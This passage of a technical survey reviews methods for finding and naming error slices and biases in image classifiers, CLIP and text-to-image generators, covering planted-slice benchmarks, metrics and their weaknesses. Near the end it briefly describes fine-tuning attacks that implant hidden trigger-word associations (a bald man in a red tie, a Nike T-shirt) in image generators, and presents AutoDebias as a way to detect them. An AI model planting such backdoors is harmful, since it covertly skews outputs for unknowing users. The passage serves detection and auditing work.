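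AdaVision's users collected images for each topic while looking for failures. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-H/14 on 600 of these images, 20 from each of 30 topics. Accuracy rose from 72.6% to 91.2% on new images from these topics and from 76.7% to 90.6% on matching photographs from Google, so the improvement was not limited to one image source. Overall accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 88.4%.

They also checked whether the repair had replaced one shortcut with another. The original model often mistook lemons next to tea for consommé, a clear soup. If fine-tuning had only taught it to answer "lemon" whenever a cup was present, it would have done worse on consommé. Accuracy on 19 such control topics was 91.3% before fine-tuning and 91.9% after, so fine-tuning probably did not simply reverse the shortcut.

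### Removing concepts from the features

Some newer methods suppress a concept inside the model or its features instead of adding images. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) splits CLIP's image vectors into 50 concepts and rebuilds the vectors without the concepts tied to spurious attributes. Removing background concepts improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 22.6%. But the method identifies these concepts by comparing them with texts about the object or its background, so someone must already suspect that the background is a problem.

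The gradient method in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* does not require the user to suspect a particular concept beforehand. For each misclassified image, it calculates how the concept directions in the model's features would have to change to make the prediction more accurate. If the model relies on water to recognise waterbirds, the correction should add water to the waterbirds it missed and remove water from the landbirds it mistook for waterbirds. A direction's score is the average of the net share of missed waterbirds to which the concept is added and the net share of mistaken landbirds from which it is removed. If these shares are 70% and 60% for water, its score is 0.65, above the threshold of 0.55.

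Suppressing the top-ranked directions raised worst-group accuracy by up to 17.9 points on Waterbirds and 10.4 on CelebA. On Waterbirds, the directions mostly matched the background. On CelebA, their correlation with gender averaged only 0.16, compared with 0.12 for the other directions, so they largely did not represent gender even though suppressing them improved accuracy.

*Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses concepts to steer the training of vision transformers. For the classes used in fine-tuning, one model's accuracy rose on two test sets that are hard for classifiers, from 14.9% to 23.0% on ImageNet-A and from 36.0% to 43.5% on ObjectNet. These figures are averages over many classes, so they support the training method rather than any particular concept name.

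### What a successful repair shows about the name

Retraining often helps even without the right name. Three of the studies included a control that shows how much. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned on ordinary images of the same classes, Chen and colleagues added randomly chosen images, and Wu and colleagues blended in randomly chosen concepts. All figures are percentages:

| Repair and test | Before | Control | With the discovered names |
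|---|---|---|---|
| AdaVision, discovered topics | 72.6 | 82.5 | 91.2 |
| HiBug2, bear classifier | 78.0 | 81.7 | 83.9 |
| HiBug2, object detector | 65.1 | 65.5 | 68.3 |
| DISC, Waterbirds | 63.7 | 85.9 | 88.7 |
| DISC, MetaShift | 62.1 | 64.5 | 72.6 |
| DISC, FMoW | 32.3 | 32.1 | 36.1 |
| DISC, ISIC | 36.4 | 49.3 | 55.1 |

The control produced about half of AdaVision's gain, almost two-thirds of HiBug2's gain on bears and nearly nine-tenths of DISC's gain on Waterbirds. In that last case, about a third of the candidate concepts were nature scenes, so random choices often included a relevant background. The extra weight on rare groups probably helped too. On MetaShift, FMoW and the object detector, most or all of the gain depended on choosing the right images. (DISC's MetaShift score differs from the earlier one because it comes from separate runs.)

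Even the part of the accuracy gain that depends on which concept is chosen doesn't prove that the concept is the true spurious attribute. Wu and colleagues removed "sofa" and "bed" from the concept bank and reran DISC on MetaShift. The top concepts for cats changed from "wrinkle", "bed" and "curtain" to "fireplace", "bedrooms" and "paisley", but worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. Pictures of fireplaces probably also show living rooms and soft furnishings, so they can weaken the link between cats and interiors even if fireplaces didn't cause it. Meaningless keywords also do little harm to B2T's retraining. Kim and colleagues argue that this is because such keywords only create random groups.

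A failed repair also doesn't prove that a name is wrong. When Wu and colleagues used DISC's concepts to reweight existing images instead of blending in new ones, the AUC on skin lesions was 35.9%, no better than with ordinary training. Kim and colleagues found that robust training with the true background labels raised worst-group accuracy by 15 to 28 points on a two-class version of MetaShift, but only 0.2 to 3.7 points on a ten-class one.

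A more informative test compares the repair with one based on a rival name, using the same number of images, and measures whether the model has become less sensitive to the named attribute. Xiang and colleagues measured this sensitivity for coloured patches in photographs of skin lesions. They used concept descriptions to filter patched images out of the training data, then retrained the classifier. Before retraining, adding a patch made the classifier misclassify 74.9% of the malignant lesions it had classified correctly without one. After retraining, the figure was 59.9%. This is direct evidence that the repair weakened the named shortcut, but much of it remained, perhaps because the filter missed about one in six of the images with patches.

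## Scoring methods on benchmarks with planted slices

Nobody knows the full list of error slices in an ordinary model, so researchers cannot tell how many a slice discovery method has missed. They therefore plant slices by building a known fault into a model, then check whether the method finds it.

### How to plant a slice

To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues built a framework of 1,235 tests, which they call settings. Each setting has a dataset, a model and a label for every example that records whether it belongs to the slice. The labels come from existing annotations, such as CelebA's 40 facial attributes or ImageNet's hierarchy of classes. The researchers choose a class and an attribute or subclass, then alter the data in one of three ways:

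- For a rare slice, they keep so few images of a subclass that it makes up only 1% to 10% of its class.
- For a correlation slice, they leave out images until the class and the attribute have a correlation between 0.2 and 0.8.
- For a noisy-label slice, they give 1% to 30% of a subclass the wrong label.

The number of images that must show both the class and the attribute follows from the target correlation α:

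n_both = α(n − 1) · s_class · s_attribute + n_class · n_attribute / n

Here n is the number of images, n_class and n_attribute are the numbers of images with the class and with the attribute, and each s is a standard deviation. Suppose half of 10,000 portraits show a necktie, half show glasses, and α is 0.6. Both standard deviations are 0.5, so n_both is about 0.6 × 10,000 × 0.25 + 2,500 = 4,000. Another 4,000 portraits show neither, and the 2,000 that show only one form the planted slice.

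The paper gives the standard deviation as μ(1 − μ), where μ is the share of images with the attribute. That is the formula for the variance, and the standard deviation is its square root. If the code has the same error, the planted correlations were weaker than stated, by a factor of four in this example.

The researchers trained a network on each dataset and kept the setting only if accuracy was at least ten points lower on the slice. Photographs make up four-fifths of the result:

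| Data | Rare | Correlation | Noisy-label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs | 177 | 520 | 287 | 984 |
| Chest X-rays | 15 | 176 | 30 | 221 |
| EEG recordings | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |

The EEG models detect seizures in 12-second recordings of brain activity, and in the published examples they do worse on young patients. Across all 1,235 settings, Domino found 36% of the planted slices, and earlier methods found at most 23%.

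### Failures that nobody planted

A trained model can also fail on slices that nobody planted. A necktie detector with a planted link to glasses might also miss ties behind long beards. A method that returns images of bearded men has found a real fault, but the benchmark counts the result as a miss.

To avoid such false misses, Eyuboglu and colleagues also simulated predictions. For each example, they drew a predicted probability from a distribution that depends only on the example's class and whether it belongs to the slice. On photographs, the simulated model is right 40% of the time inside the slice and 75% outside. For X-rays and EEG recordings, the accuracy outside the slice is 80%. Errors outside the slice are random, so there is probably no other slice to find.

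Simulated models are less realistic than trained ones. Their gaps are 35 or 40 points, whereas a trained model qualifies with a gap of ten. They also have no internal features, so they can't be used to test methods that cluster the audited model's own features. Methods often score higher on simulated predictions, but this may be due to the larger gaps or to the absence of other slices, so the difference doesn't show how common false misses are.

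### SpotCheck and PlaneSpot

Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, control the images instead of the predictions. Their benchmark, SpotCheck, generates simple pictures of squares, rectangles, circles and text. A network learns to classify them by whether they contain a square. Each dataset varies six to eight features, such as colour and texture. A planted slice is a combination of features, for example striped squares with text on a speckled background.

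The researchers planted each slice by giving all its training images the wrong label. The networks then got 99% of the other images right and almost none of those in the slices. The researchers therefore knew every error slice and could count false alarms as well as misses. A returned group belongs to a true slice if at least 80% of the group's images come from that slice. A slice counts as found if the groups that belong to it together contain at least 80% of the slice's images. The discovery rate is the share of true slices found, and the false discovery rate is the share of returned groups that belong to no true slice.

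PlaneSpot is also theirs. Before clustering, it compresses the audited model's features to two dimensions and adds the model's confidence as a third. They compared it with Domino, Spotlight and Barlow, a method based on decision trees. They then repeated the test on photographs from COCO, with slices such as "elephants with people" and both 80% thresholds lowered to 50%:

| Method | SpotCheck, discovery rate | SpotCheck, false discovery rate | COCO, discovery rate |
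|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.48 |

All four methods found far fewer slices in photographs, even with the easier thresholds. The COCO models probably had other failures too, so false misses may explain part of the drop. For the same reason, the researchers could not calculate a false discovery rate for COCO.

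The methods did worse when a model had more planted slices, often because they merged several true slices into one group. Merging is a particular problem for naming because no single specific phrase fits a merged group. The researchers examined ten cases where PlaneSpot merged slices, and in eight the slices were clearly separate on its two-dimensional map, so the error came from the clustering step.

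Results also depended on settings. In a tuning run, Domino's discovery rate was 0.72 when γ, the weight it gives to labels and predictions, was 10, but 0.48 when γ was 5. Plumb and colleagues could choose the better value because they knew the true slices, which an auditor doesn't know.

Planting can also fail. In 25 of 90 COCO models, at least one intended slice didn't produce the required 20-point drop in recall. Even with drawn shapes, only mislabelling the whole slice worked reliably. Flipping half of its labels at random worked in 36 of 50 models, flipping 30% worked in five, and leaving the slice out of training worked in none. Real training data rarely contain a group in which every label is wrong, and Plumb and colleagues leave open whether natural error slices behave like planted ones.

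### Later methods on dcbench

The public version of Domino's framework, dcbench, offers 886 settings, all using photographs. Of these, 520 have correlation slices, 118 have rare slices and 248 have noisy-label slices. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, found that some of the models did better on a planted slice than overall, so they scored methods only on the worst slice in each setting.

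Their own method, MCSD, links each image to its ten nearest neighbours in CLIP's space. It then gives each image a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, choosing the weights that maximise

Σᵢ wᵢlᵢ + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ

where lᵢ is the audited model's loss on image i, and qᵢⱼ is 1 if image j is among the neighbours of image i and 0 otherwise. A cap on the total weight limits the size of the slice. The first sum favours images that the model gets wrong, and the second favours images that are neighbours of each other. λ sets the balance between the two. MCSD doesn't name the slice, so a person has to look at the images.

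The table gives precision-at-10, followed by average precision, which takes the whole ranking into account:

| Method | Correlation | Rare | Noisy-label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlight | 0.323 / 0.289 | 0.287 / 0.164 | 0.432 / 0.227 |
| PlaneSpot | 0.261 / 0.218 | 0.181 / 0.143 | 0.294 / 0.188 |
| Domino | 0.362 / 0.299 | 0.525 / 0.377 | 0.517 / 0.313 |
| MCSD | 0.474 / 0.403 | 0.611 / 0.524 | 0.606 / 0.384 |

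MCSD leads throughout. PlaneSpot comes last, although it did best on both SpotCheck and COCO. The difference may come from how the slices were planted. A network that has learned the wrong answer for an entire group probably represents that group distinctly, which helps a method that clusters the network's own features.

Even the scores of a single method vary between papers. *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) tested Domino on all 1,235 settings and, on photographs, measured 0.45 for correlation slices, 0.40 for rare ones and 0.60 for noisy-label ones. Rare slices were the hardest for Domino in these tests but the easiest in those of Yu and colleagues, so scores from different papers can't be ranked together. InfEmbed, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, scored 0.55 for correlation slices, 0.65 for rare ones and 0.67 for noisy-label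 ones in the same comparison.

### Scores that need no planted answer

Yu and colleagues also propose *manifold compactness*, a measure that works without slice labels. It is the average number of an image's ten nearest neighbours that are in the same slice as the image. If four images in a slice have 3, 2, 2 and 1 neighbours there, the compactness is 8/4 = 2. To compare methods fairly, they give all slices the same size.

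The measure ranked the four methods in the same order as precision-at-10 for rare and noisy-label slices. For correlation slices, it ranked Spotlight above Domino. MCSD's high compactness is weak evidence of its quality, because compactness is part of what the method maximises.

The errors in a compact slice don't necessarily share a cause, either. On chest X-rays from CheXpert, MCSD found a slice of ill patients on whom accuracy was 31.5%, compared with 45.5% for all ill patients. The images sampled from the slice were all frontal views. The view is one of the most visible differences between X-rays, so images with the same view tend to be neighbours whatever the classifier relies on. An auditor would need to measure accuracy on all frontal views of ill patients before attributing the low accuracy to the view.

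Konforti and colleagues use a similar score to decide which of CB-SLICE's groups a person should read first. The score is higher when the errors in a group share the same wrong prediction and the images lie close together, and lower when the group is very small. This ordering can save reading time, but a high-scoring group can still have a misleading name.

### What precision-at-10 hides

Suppose a true slice has 100 images, and a method ranks ten of them first and spreads the other 90 evenly over the next 900 places. Precision-at-10 is still 1.0 because it ignores every place after the tenth. Average precision, the mean of the precision at each place where a true member appears, is only 0.23. MCSD's results for noisy-label slices show a similar gap, with a precision-at-10 of 0.606 and an average precision of 0.384.

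Domino's framework also favors methods that return many groups, because it uses the true labels to pick the best match for each slice. If a true slice contains 10% of the images, ten images picked at random score 0.10 on average. The best of 25 random groups scores about 0.32, and the best of 216, the number of groups FACTS fits on NICO++, scores about 0.43. A fairer test would choose the best match on half the images and score it on the other half.

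A group can also be pure but too narrow. Plumb and colleagues point to examples in the Domino paper where the planted slice was people wearing glasses, but the returned images showed men wearing glasses. For the slices "people with brown hair" and "smiling people", the images showed women. Every image belongs to the planted slice, so precision is perfect, yet an auditor could wrongly conclude that the classifier is biased by gender. The discovery rate reduces this risk by requiring that most of the slice be found.

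### Scoring the name

A group can score well even if its name is wrong, so names need a separate score. Eyuboglu and colleagues accept a name only if it is the planted attribute or a WordNet synonym. This rule is easy to reproduce but strict. If the planted attribute is "eyeglasses", then "wearing spectacles to read" could be marked wrong, depending on how the matching treats longer phrases.

A more lenient score counts a slice as correctly named if the right name is anywhere in the top ten, which is why Domino's results look much better by that measure. But the auditor then has to rule out up to nine wrong names for each slice. If each check takes 50 matching images, checking all ten names takes 500 images.

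Another option is to turn the proposed name and the true one into vectors with a text encoder and measure their similarity. This gives partial credit for paraphrases, but it can also give a high score to a name with the opposite meaning, such as "patients without a chest drain" when the true name is "patients with a chest drain", because the two share a topic and almost all their words.

A language model can judge meaning more flexibly, as in PairedImageSets, but the result depends on the question it is given. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues scored names directly on GESD, but they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro only whether each name was *related* to an expert-written slice. This standard is loose, because a related name can still describe something that only accompanies the right answer. Other recent benchmarks, including SAIA's 130 models (2025) and the X-ray pairs for RadDiff (2026), also score descriptions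 directly, although the X-ray pairs test differences between sets of images, not a model's failures.

### Causes and companions

All these measures compare a name with the planted answer without testing the model. They can therefore distinguish a cause of the errors from a correlate only if the planted attribute causes the errors and the scoring rejects attributes that merely correlate with it.

A drop in accuracy on the planted slice doesn't guarantee that the first condition holds. Plumb and colleagues warn that a narrower group within the slice may cause the whole drop. For example, if a model fails only on elephants with *seated* people, its accuracy on "elephants with people" will fall too. This problem is less likely with SAIA's models, because their designers built the reliance into them.

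Simulated predictions meet the condition by design, since only class and slice membership affect the chance of an error. If the planted attribute is glasses and a method returns "elderly", that attribute must be a correlate. Exact matching correctly rejects it, while a lenient judge might accept "elderly person with glasses". SpotCheck is less useful here because it varies most features independently, so few correlates exist that could mislead a method.

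A direct test would plant one attribute, leave a known co-occurring attribute in the data and count how often a method names each. The name scores for Domino and GH-ESD don't separate wrong names that describe a co-occurring attribute from names unrelated to the slice.

InfEmbed provides evidence about the causes of errors without relying on words. It groups test images whose predictions were influenced by the same training images, because Wang and colleagues want the errors in a slice to be "wrong for the same reason". One ImageNet slice contained both vine snakes and analogue clocks. The training images that most increased the loss on this slice all showed a clock hand, which resembles a thin snake. A benchmark built from annotated attributes would be unlikely to include such a slice.

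Wang and colleagues also planted a tag, a stripe or a blur in every training X-ray from one age group and left the test images unmarked. InfEmbed found a slice of misclassified test images from that group. About 80% of the training images that most increased the loss on this slice came from the same group and so carried the planted mark. Training images of the correct class would normally lower the loss, so the mark is a likely reason for the errors. A person still has to identify the feature that the harmful training images share.

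## Finding unexpected failures in vision-language and text-to-image models

Most of the methods so far audit a classifier with a fixed list of classes, so each image has a right answer. General models such as CLIP, chatbots that answer questions about pictures, and text-to-image generators accept any text, and often there is no right answer to compare their outputs with. For example, no label gives the correct order when CLIP ranks photographs by how well they fit "a photo of a CEO". SAIA avoided this problem by comparing CLIP's scores with and without an attribute, but an auditor must first think of the attribute.

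The training data are also usually secret or too large to search, so an auditor can't count, for example, how often umbrellas appeared with rain. The models that describe the failures may share them, because many captioners and image generators contain CLIP and may miss the same details.

### Sentences that the model treats as alike

Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023), in *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*, find errors without labels. If a model gives the same output for two inputs that mean different things, it must be wrong about at least one of them. Their system, MultiMon, looks for such pairs in CLIP's text encoder, which many image generators use to read prompts. It has three steps:

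1. MultiMon compares all pairs of sentences in a collection of captions. It keeps the 150 pairs with the most similar CLIP vectors, provided that DistilRoBERTa, a text-only language model, gives the two sentences a similarity below 0.7.
2. GPT-4 reads these pairs and describes general types of failure, for example that the encoder ignores words such as "few" and "many".
3. GPT-4 writes 82 new pairs for each description. A pair counts as a success if its CLIP similarity is above 0.88, because image generators tend to draw indistinguishable pictures for such pairs.

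The third step tests each name on new examples, as an auditor would test the name of an error slice. GPT-4 named 14 types of failure, including negation, quantity and spatial relations. For 12 of them, at least half of the new pairs succeeded, and for seven, at least three-quarters did. When GPT-4 guessed without seeing any pairs, it named only two of the 14, with an average success rate of 29.3%. The names therefore came mostly from CLIP's behaviour rather than GPT-4's prior knowledge of it.

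The failures also appeared in generated images. Tong and colleagues inspected the output of five text-to-image models (three versions of Stable Diffusion, DALL-E and Midjourney 5.1). The models made a mistake on 80.0% of MultiMon's pairs, compared with 20.5% of pairs from a baseline.

MultiMon's weak point is its reliance on DistilRoBERTa, because it discards a pair like "a dog on a sofa" and "a dog not on a sofa" if DistilRoBERTa also gives the two similar vectors. The researchers acknowledge that many pairs with different meanings lie above the 0.7 limit. MultiMon still found failures with negation, but it can't find a failure that both models share completely. Its results also depend on the captions it searches. Differences in tense turned up in only one of the two collections, and differences in number only in the other.

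### Exploring what a search favours

An auditor of CLIP may want to know which photographs of people it considers most CEO-like. Slyman, Kahng and Lee (2023), in *VLSlice*, built a tool for such questions. The user enters a plain caption, "a photo of a person", and a more specific one, "a photo of a CEO". VLSlice takes the 3,000 images that fit the plain caption best and computes for each

change = percentile for "CEO" − percentile for "person"

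A portrait at the 97th percentile for both captions has a change of 0. It may rank high for both because it is a very clear picture of a person. A photograph that rises from the 60th percentile to the 90th has a change of 0.30. VLSlice clusters images that look alike and have similar changes. The user then gathers clusters into a slice and names it. The user can also ask for "counterfactual" clusters, which resemble the slice but have changes of the opposite sign.

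Twenty-two people with training in AI tried either VLSlice or a plain list sorted by the same score, using 8.1 million image crops. Those with VLSlice collected about 85 more images per task. Their slices were also more coherent, measured by how well annotators could spot unrelated images that the researchers had added. For CEOs, the annotators' F1 score was 0.59 with VLSlice and 0.42 with the list. For "a nice house", the scores were 0.46 and 0.20. One user found that people with dark skin tended to drop in the CEO ranking.

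The counterfactual clusters help users notice when a slice's name is too broad. Several people using the plain list labelled a slice "formal wear" although it contained only men in suits, and list users were still confident that their slices were coherent. A VLSlice user who had made the same mistake noticed it while exploring, renamed the slice "men in suits" and looked for women's formal clothes separately.

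In VLSlice, CLIP selects the 3,000 images and clusters them, but it is also the model being audited. If CLIP doesn't recognise someone as a person, the user never sees that photograph. Slyman and colleagues therefore warn against using VLSlice to argue that a bias is absent.

### Counting entities in the top results

*SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for associations. BLIP captions up to 2,000 images of a concept such as faces. Llama 3.1 extracts the objects and descriptions, called entities, and clustering then merges synonyms such as "tv" and "television". The audited model ranks the images for a query, and SPELUNKA compares each entity's share of the top results with its share of the whole set. It reports differences of at least five percentage points whose 95% bootstrap interval excludes zero. Unlike Bias-to-Text, which mines caption keywords, SPELUNKA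 requires no misclassified images.

The researchers tested three versions of CLIP and two similar models, AIMv2 and SigLIP. For the query "person", they checked 15 associations from one collection of faces, FairFace, on another, UTKFace. The direction was the same for 14 of them, though some became much weaker. The table gives five of them, in percentage points:

| Entity | Model | FairFace | UTKFace |
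|---|---|---|---|
| Asian woman | AIMv2 | +18.7 | +16.8 |
| Asian man | AIMv2 | +16.9 | +11.9 |
| Smiling | AIMv2 | +12.3 | +6.0 |
| Shirt | CLIP ViT-B/16 | +6.1 | +0.4 |
| Smiling | CLIP ViT-L/14 | −8.7 | +2.0 |

Parent and colleagues argue that a biased captioner doesn't change the direction of an association. Let α be the share of images with an entity in which the captioner mentions it, and β the share of images without the entity in which it mentions it anyway. On average,

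observed difference = (α − β) × true difference

Suppose 20% of all images and 40% of the top results show a tie. If captions mention a tie in 60% of the images that show one (α = 0.60) and 5% of those that don't (β = 0.05), they mention a tie in 16% of all images and 27% of the top results. The difference shrinks from 20 percentage points to 11.

The proof assumes that α and β are the same in the top results as in the whole set, which is doubtful if the captioner shares the audited model's associations. Suppose 20% of the images in each set show a tie, but the top results contain more suits, and the captioner tends to mention a tie when it sees a suit without one. If β is 0.20 in the top results and 0.05 overall, ties appear in the captions of 28% of the top results and 16% of all images. SPELUNKA would then report a 12-point association with ties that doesn't exist. Repeating the test on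 UTKFace with the same captioner could reproduce the error.

The mathematical guarantee is also too weak for small differences. With 2,000 images and 100 top results, it holds at 95% confidence only if the expected observed difference exceeds about 15 points. Only two of the 15 FairFace associations were larger than that. The bootstrap is less strict, but SPELUNKA applies it to many entities at once, so some will pass by chance.

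The best evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers turned a random half of a set of television photographs grey and used CLIP to rank all of them for "expensive". None of the top 20 was grey, which would happen by chance about once in a million times. Because the researchers chose the grey pictures at random, no other attribute could explain the result. When they removed the "black-and-white" direction from the query's vector, grey pictures appeared in roughly their usual proportion. The associations with smiling and with Asian faces lack this kind of support.

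The researchers also used the 16 most over- or under-represented entities to predict which images would rank in the top 5%. The average AUROC over six queries was 0.93, compared with 0.79 for an adaptation of Domino. This shows that the entities describe the ranking well, but not that they are spurious, since "bracelet" would be a good reason to rank a picture highly for "jewelry".

### From real errors to tested links

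Questions about a picture usually do have right answers, which makes errors easy to find even for a general model. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, started from 55,911 multiple-choice questions in existing benchmarks, 11,225 of which GPT-4o had answered wrongly. They narrowed these down in three rounds:

- GPT-4o judged which errors came from a spurious attribute and named it, which left 1,717.
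- Two of the researchers reviewed these, corrected the names where necessary and kept 194.
- For each of the 194, Stable Diffusion drew ten scenes with the attribute and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. The researchers kept the link if at least one of three models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-VL-Max) did at least 30 points worse with the attribute. This left 124.

In one example, an umbrella in the picture leads a model to answer that the weather is rainy, even though the sun is visible. The test pictures therefore show sunny scenes with and without an umbrella.

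These counts help estimate how often a named attribute causes the errors. Of the names that people had approved, 64% passed the last test, but only 7% of GPT-4o's original proposals survived both rounds. The 64% is probably too high. With ten pictures per group, a 30-point gap is a difference of three pictures, and a model that gets half the pictures right whatever they show would reach it by chance 13% of the time. If three such models made independent errors, at least one would reach it about a third of the time. The two groups also contain different scenes, so an extra object may have made a picture harder without suggesting the wrong answer.

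Yang and colleagues then tested 15 models, all from 2025 or earlier. On the 124 original questions, every model scored below random guessing (40.7%). The best two, Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen2.5-32B, got 37.9%. GPT-4o's 15.3% means little, because the researchers had selected questions that it got wrong. GPT-4o scored 47.0% on the generated pictures with the attribute, compared with 82.7% on ordinary questions. This gap was at least 30 points for every model, including those that had no part in choosing the links. Telling GPT-4o to watch for spurious features raised its accuracy on the original questions from 16.1% to 41.9%.

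The researchers also asked whether training on some links helps with others. They fine-tuned two models on most of the links and tested them on real questions about the remaining ones:

| Training material | Llama, unseen links | Llama, ordinary questions | Qwen, unseen links | Qwen, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 73.4% | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Ordinary questions | 48.8% | 71.2% | 34.4% | 79.8% |
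| Original errors | 59.2% | 66.5% | 45.6% | 81.4% |
| Generated pictures with the attribute | 80.0% | 56.8% | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Generated pictures and ordinary questions | 71.2% | 64.7% | 64.8% | 74.5% |

Training on generated pictures roughly doubled accuracy on unseen links. Yang and colleagues suggest that the models learned to attend to the whole scene. But the obvious answer is wrong in every one of these pictures, so the models may instead have learned to avoid it. That would also explain why they lost 14 to 17 points on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is often right. Adding pictures in which the umbrella does accompany rain would help separate the two explanations.

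### Bias without an error

A text-to-image model can be biased even if every picture fits the prompt. "A photo of a doctor" doesn't specify the doctor's sex, so a picture of either a man or a woman fits. Bias here means that the distribution of pictures is skewed relative to a reference distribution that somebody has chosen. In *Quantifying Bias in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2023) measure distribution bias separately from hallucination and from what they call the generative miss-rate. *Exploring Bias in over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) used the same three measures and found a trade-off between artistic style and bias.

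Auditors used to check a few attributes chosen in advance, mainly gender, age and race. *OpenBias* (2024), by D'Incà, Peruzzo and colleagues, instead has a language model propose possible biases from a set of captions, each with a question and possible answers. The text-to-image model under audit generates images from the captions, and a visual question answering model answers the questions about each image. OpenBias then counts the answers.

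The reference is an equal share for each answer. If pₖ is the share of pictures with answer k, and K is the number of possible answers, the severity is

severity = 1 + (Σₖ pₖ log pₖ) / log K

This is 1 minus the normalised entropy. It is 0 if all answers are equally common and 1 if every picture gets the same answer. Suppose 80% of the doctors are men and 20% are women. With base-2 logarithms,

0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2 = −0.258 − 0.464 = −0.722

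Since log₂ 2 = 1, the severity is 1 − 0.722 = 0.28. A split of 95 to 5 gives 0.71. The score doesn't depend on which gender is the majority, so 80% women would also give 0.28.

The severity score depends on the list of answers. If the language model adds a third option that no picture receives, the same 80 to 20 split scores 1 − 0.722 / 1.585 = 0.54. The score nearly doubles although the pictures haven't changed, so an auditor should compare scores only between questions with the same number of answers.

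Two related methods also start from open-ended lists of biases. *TIBET* (2024) identifies likely biases for a given prompt and measures them with counterfactual versions of that prompt. *GradBias* (D'Incà, Peruzzo and colleagues, 2024) examines how individual words in a prompt influence a bias.

### Which reference to choose

Equal shares are only one option. Another is the real population. An auditor can measure the distance from any reference q with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σₖ pₖ log₂(pₖ / qₖ), which equals the unnormalised severity when q is uniform. US labour statistics list 84.7% of police officers and 98.5% of air-conditioning installers as men. Suppose a generator draws 80% men for both:

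| Prompt | Distance from equal shares | Distance from the workforce |
|---|---|---|
| Police officer | 0.28, too many men | 0.01, slightly too few men |
| Air-conditioning installer | 0.28, too many men | 0.51, too few men |

The same pictures of installers show too many men by one standard and too few by the other, and no measurement can settle which standard is right. Someone illustrating a careers brochure may want equal shares so that nobody feels excluded, but equal shares may not suit a report on the present workforce. For attributes such as the colour of a car, the shares may not matter to anyone. The auditor should choose the standard before counting the pictures and explain the choice.

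### Searching for skewed prompts

In *MINETHEGAP*, Cohen, Spingarn and colleagues (2025) object that a bias goes unnoticed unless someone can phrase it as a question with a short list of answers. For the prompt "The person is holding a hotdog with onions on it", OpenBias proposed the person's gender, age and activity, which could not be determined because no person was visible in the pictures. It also proposed the type of food, which the prompt already specifies. For 200 prompts that Cohen and colleagues consider biased, OpenBias found only 19 distinct biases.

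MineTheGap replaces the list of answers with a set of sentences. For each prompt, a language model (Llama 3.1-8B) writes 15 variations, such as "a photo of a female doctor" and "a photo of a doctor in a clinic". The generator makes 15 pictures from the original prompt, and CLIP compares every picture with every variation. A variation that fits none of the pictures describes something the generator left out.

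The method finds each variation's highest similarity to any picture and takes the fourth-lowest of these 15 values. It does the same for the pictures, averages the two results and divides by the mean of all similarities. Lower scores mean more skew. Suppose, in a smaller example that uses the lowest value instead of the fourth-lowest, that the variations are "a male nurse" and "a female nurse", and CLIP gives 0.30 for a match and 0.24 for a mismatch. With two pictures of women, the highest similarity is 0.24 for "a male nurse", 0.30 for "a female nurse" and 0.30 for each picture. The score is the average of 0.24 and 0.30, divided by the mean similarity of 0.27, which is 1.00. With one picture of a woman and one of a man, the score is 0.30 / 0.27, or 1.11.

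The method then searches for prompts with low scores. In each round it scores 15 short prompts, keeps the five lowest-scoring, has the language model write two altered versions of each, and adds five new prompts. Cohen and colleagues ran this search 50 times for each of four generators. FLUX.1 Schnell was the most skewed and Stable Diffusion 1.4 the least. FLUX always drew a certain dog on grass, and for one prompt it drew only male scientists. It could draw female scientists when the prompt asked for them, so the skew is in what it draws by default.

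In a user study, 30 people per question compared pictures from a mined prompt with pictures from a random one. The majority considered the mined prompt less biased in only four of 40 questions. The difference in scores correlated with people's votes at 0.71. This correlation may be slightly optimistic, because the fourth-lowest value was also the setting that agreed best with the same votes.

The comparison with OpenBias is less decisive. For 40 professions, the researchers correlated the skew in the pictures with how uneven the real workforce is. The rank correlation was 0.72 for MineTheGap and 0.64 for OpenBias. But MineTheGap's correlation fell to 0.63 and 0.62 when other image-text models replaced CLIP. With only 40 professions, a correlation of 0.72 also has a 95% interval of roughly 0.53 to 0.84.

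MineTheGap also depends on the variations the language model writes. For "a landmark in daylight", they included a monument in the rain and a cityscape in artificial light, so a generator that followed the prompt would lose points. Of the 15 variations for "a photo of a doctor", 13 concern the setting or what the doctor is doing, and only two mention the doctor's sex. Missing settings were therefore the most common finding. In one example, pictures for "A person wears purple and black striped socks" showed only the socks, which may bore a user but harms nobody. The researchers can steer the search by asking for variations in gender, race and age, so a person again decides which skews matter.

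Because CLIP has trouble with quantities, a text-to-image model that uses CLIP's text encoder may not distinguish "a few" from "many", and a CLIP-based score may miss the error.

### Implanted associations

An attacker can deliberately bias a text-to-image model by fine-tuning it so that prompts containing both "president" and "writing" produce a bald man with a red tie, or so that certain words produce a Nike T-shirt. The attack costs about $10 to $15. *AutoDebias* (Cai, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) looks for these associations by showing a vision-language model the prompt and a few of the resulting pictures. The model lists attributes that the prompt didn't specify, along with alternatives. Each attribute's severity is the share of pictures that have it minus the expected share.

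With an expected share of 50%, the 80 to 20 split has a severity of 0.30, but AutoDebias flags only severities above 0.6. Even a generator that drew only men would score 0.50, so this rule can't flag any gender skew if equal shares are the reference. It suits attributes that should almost never appear, such as a mohawk on a doctor.

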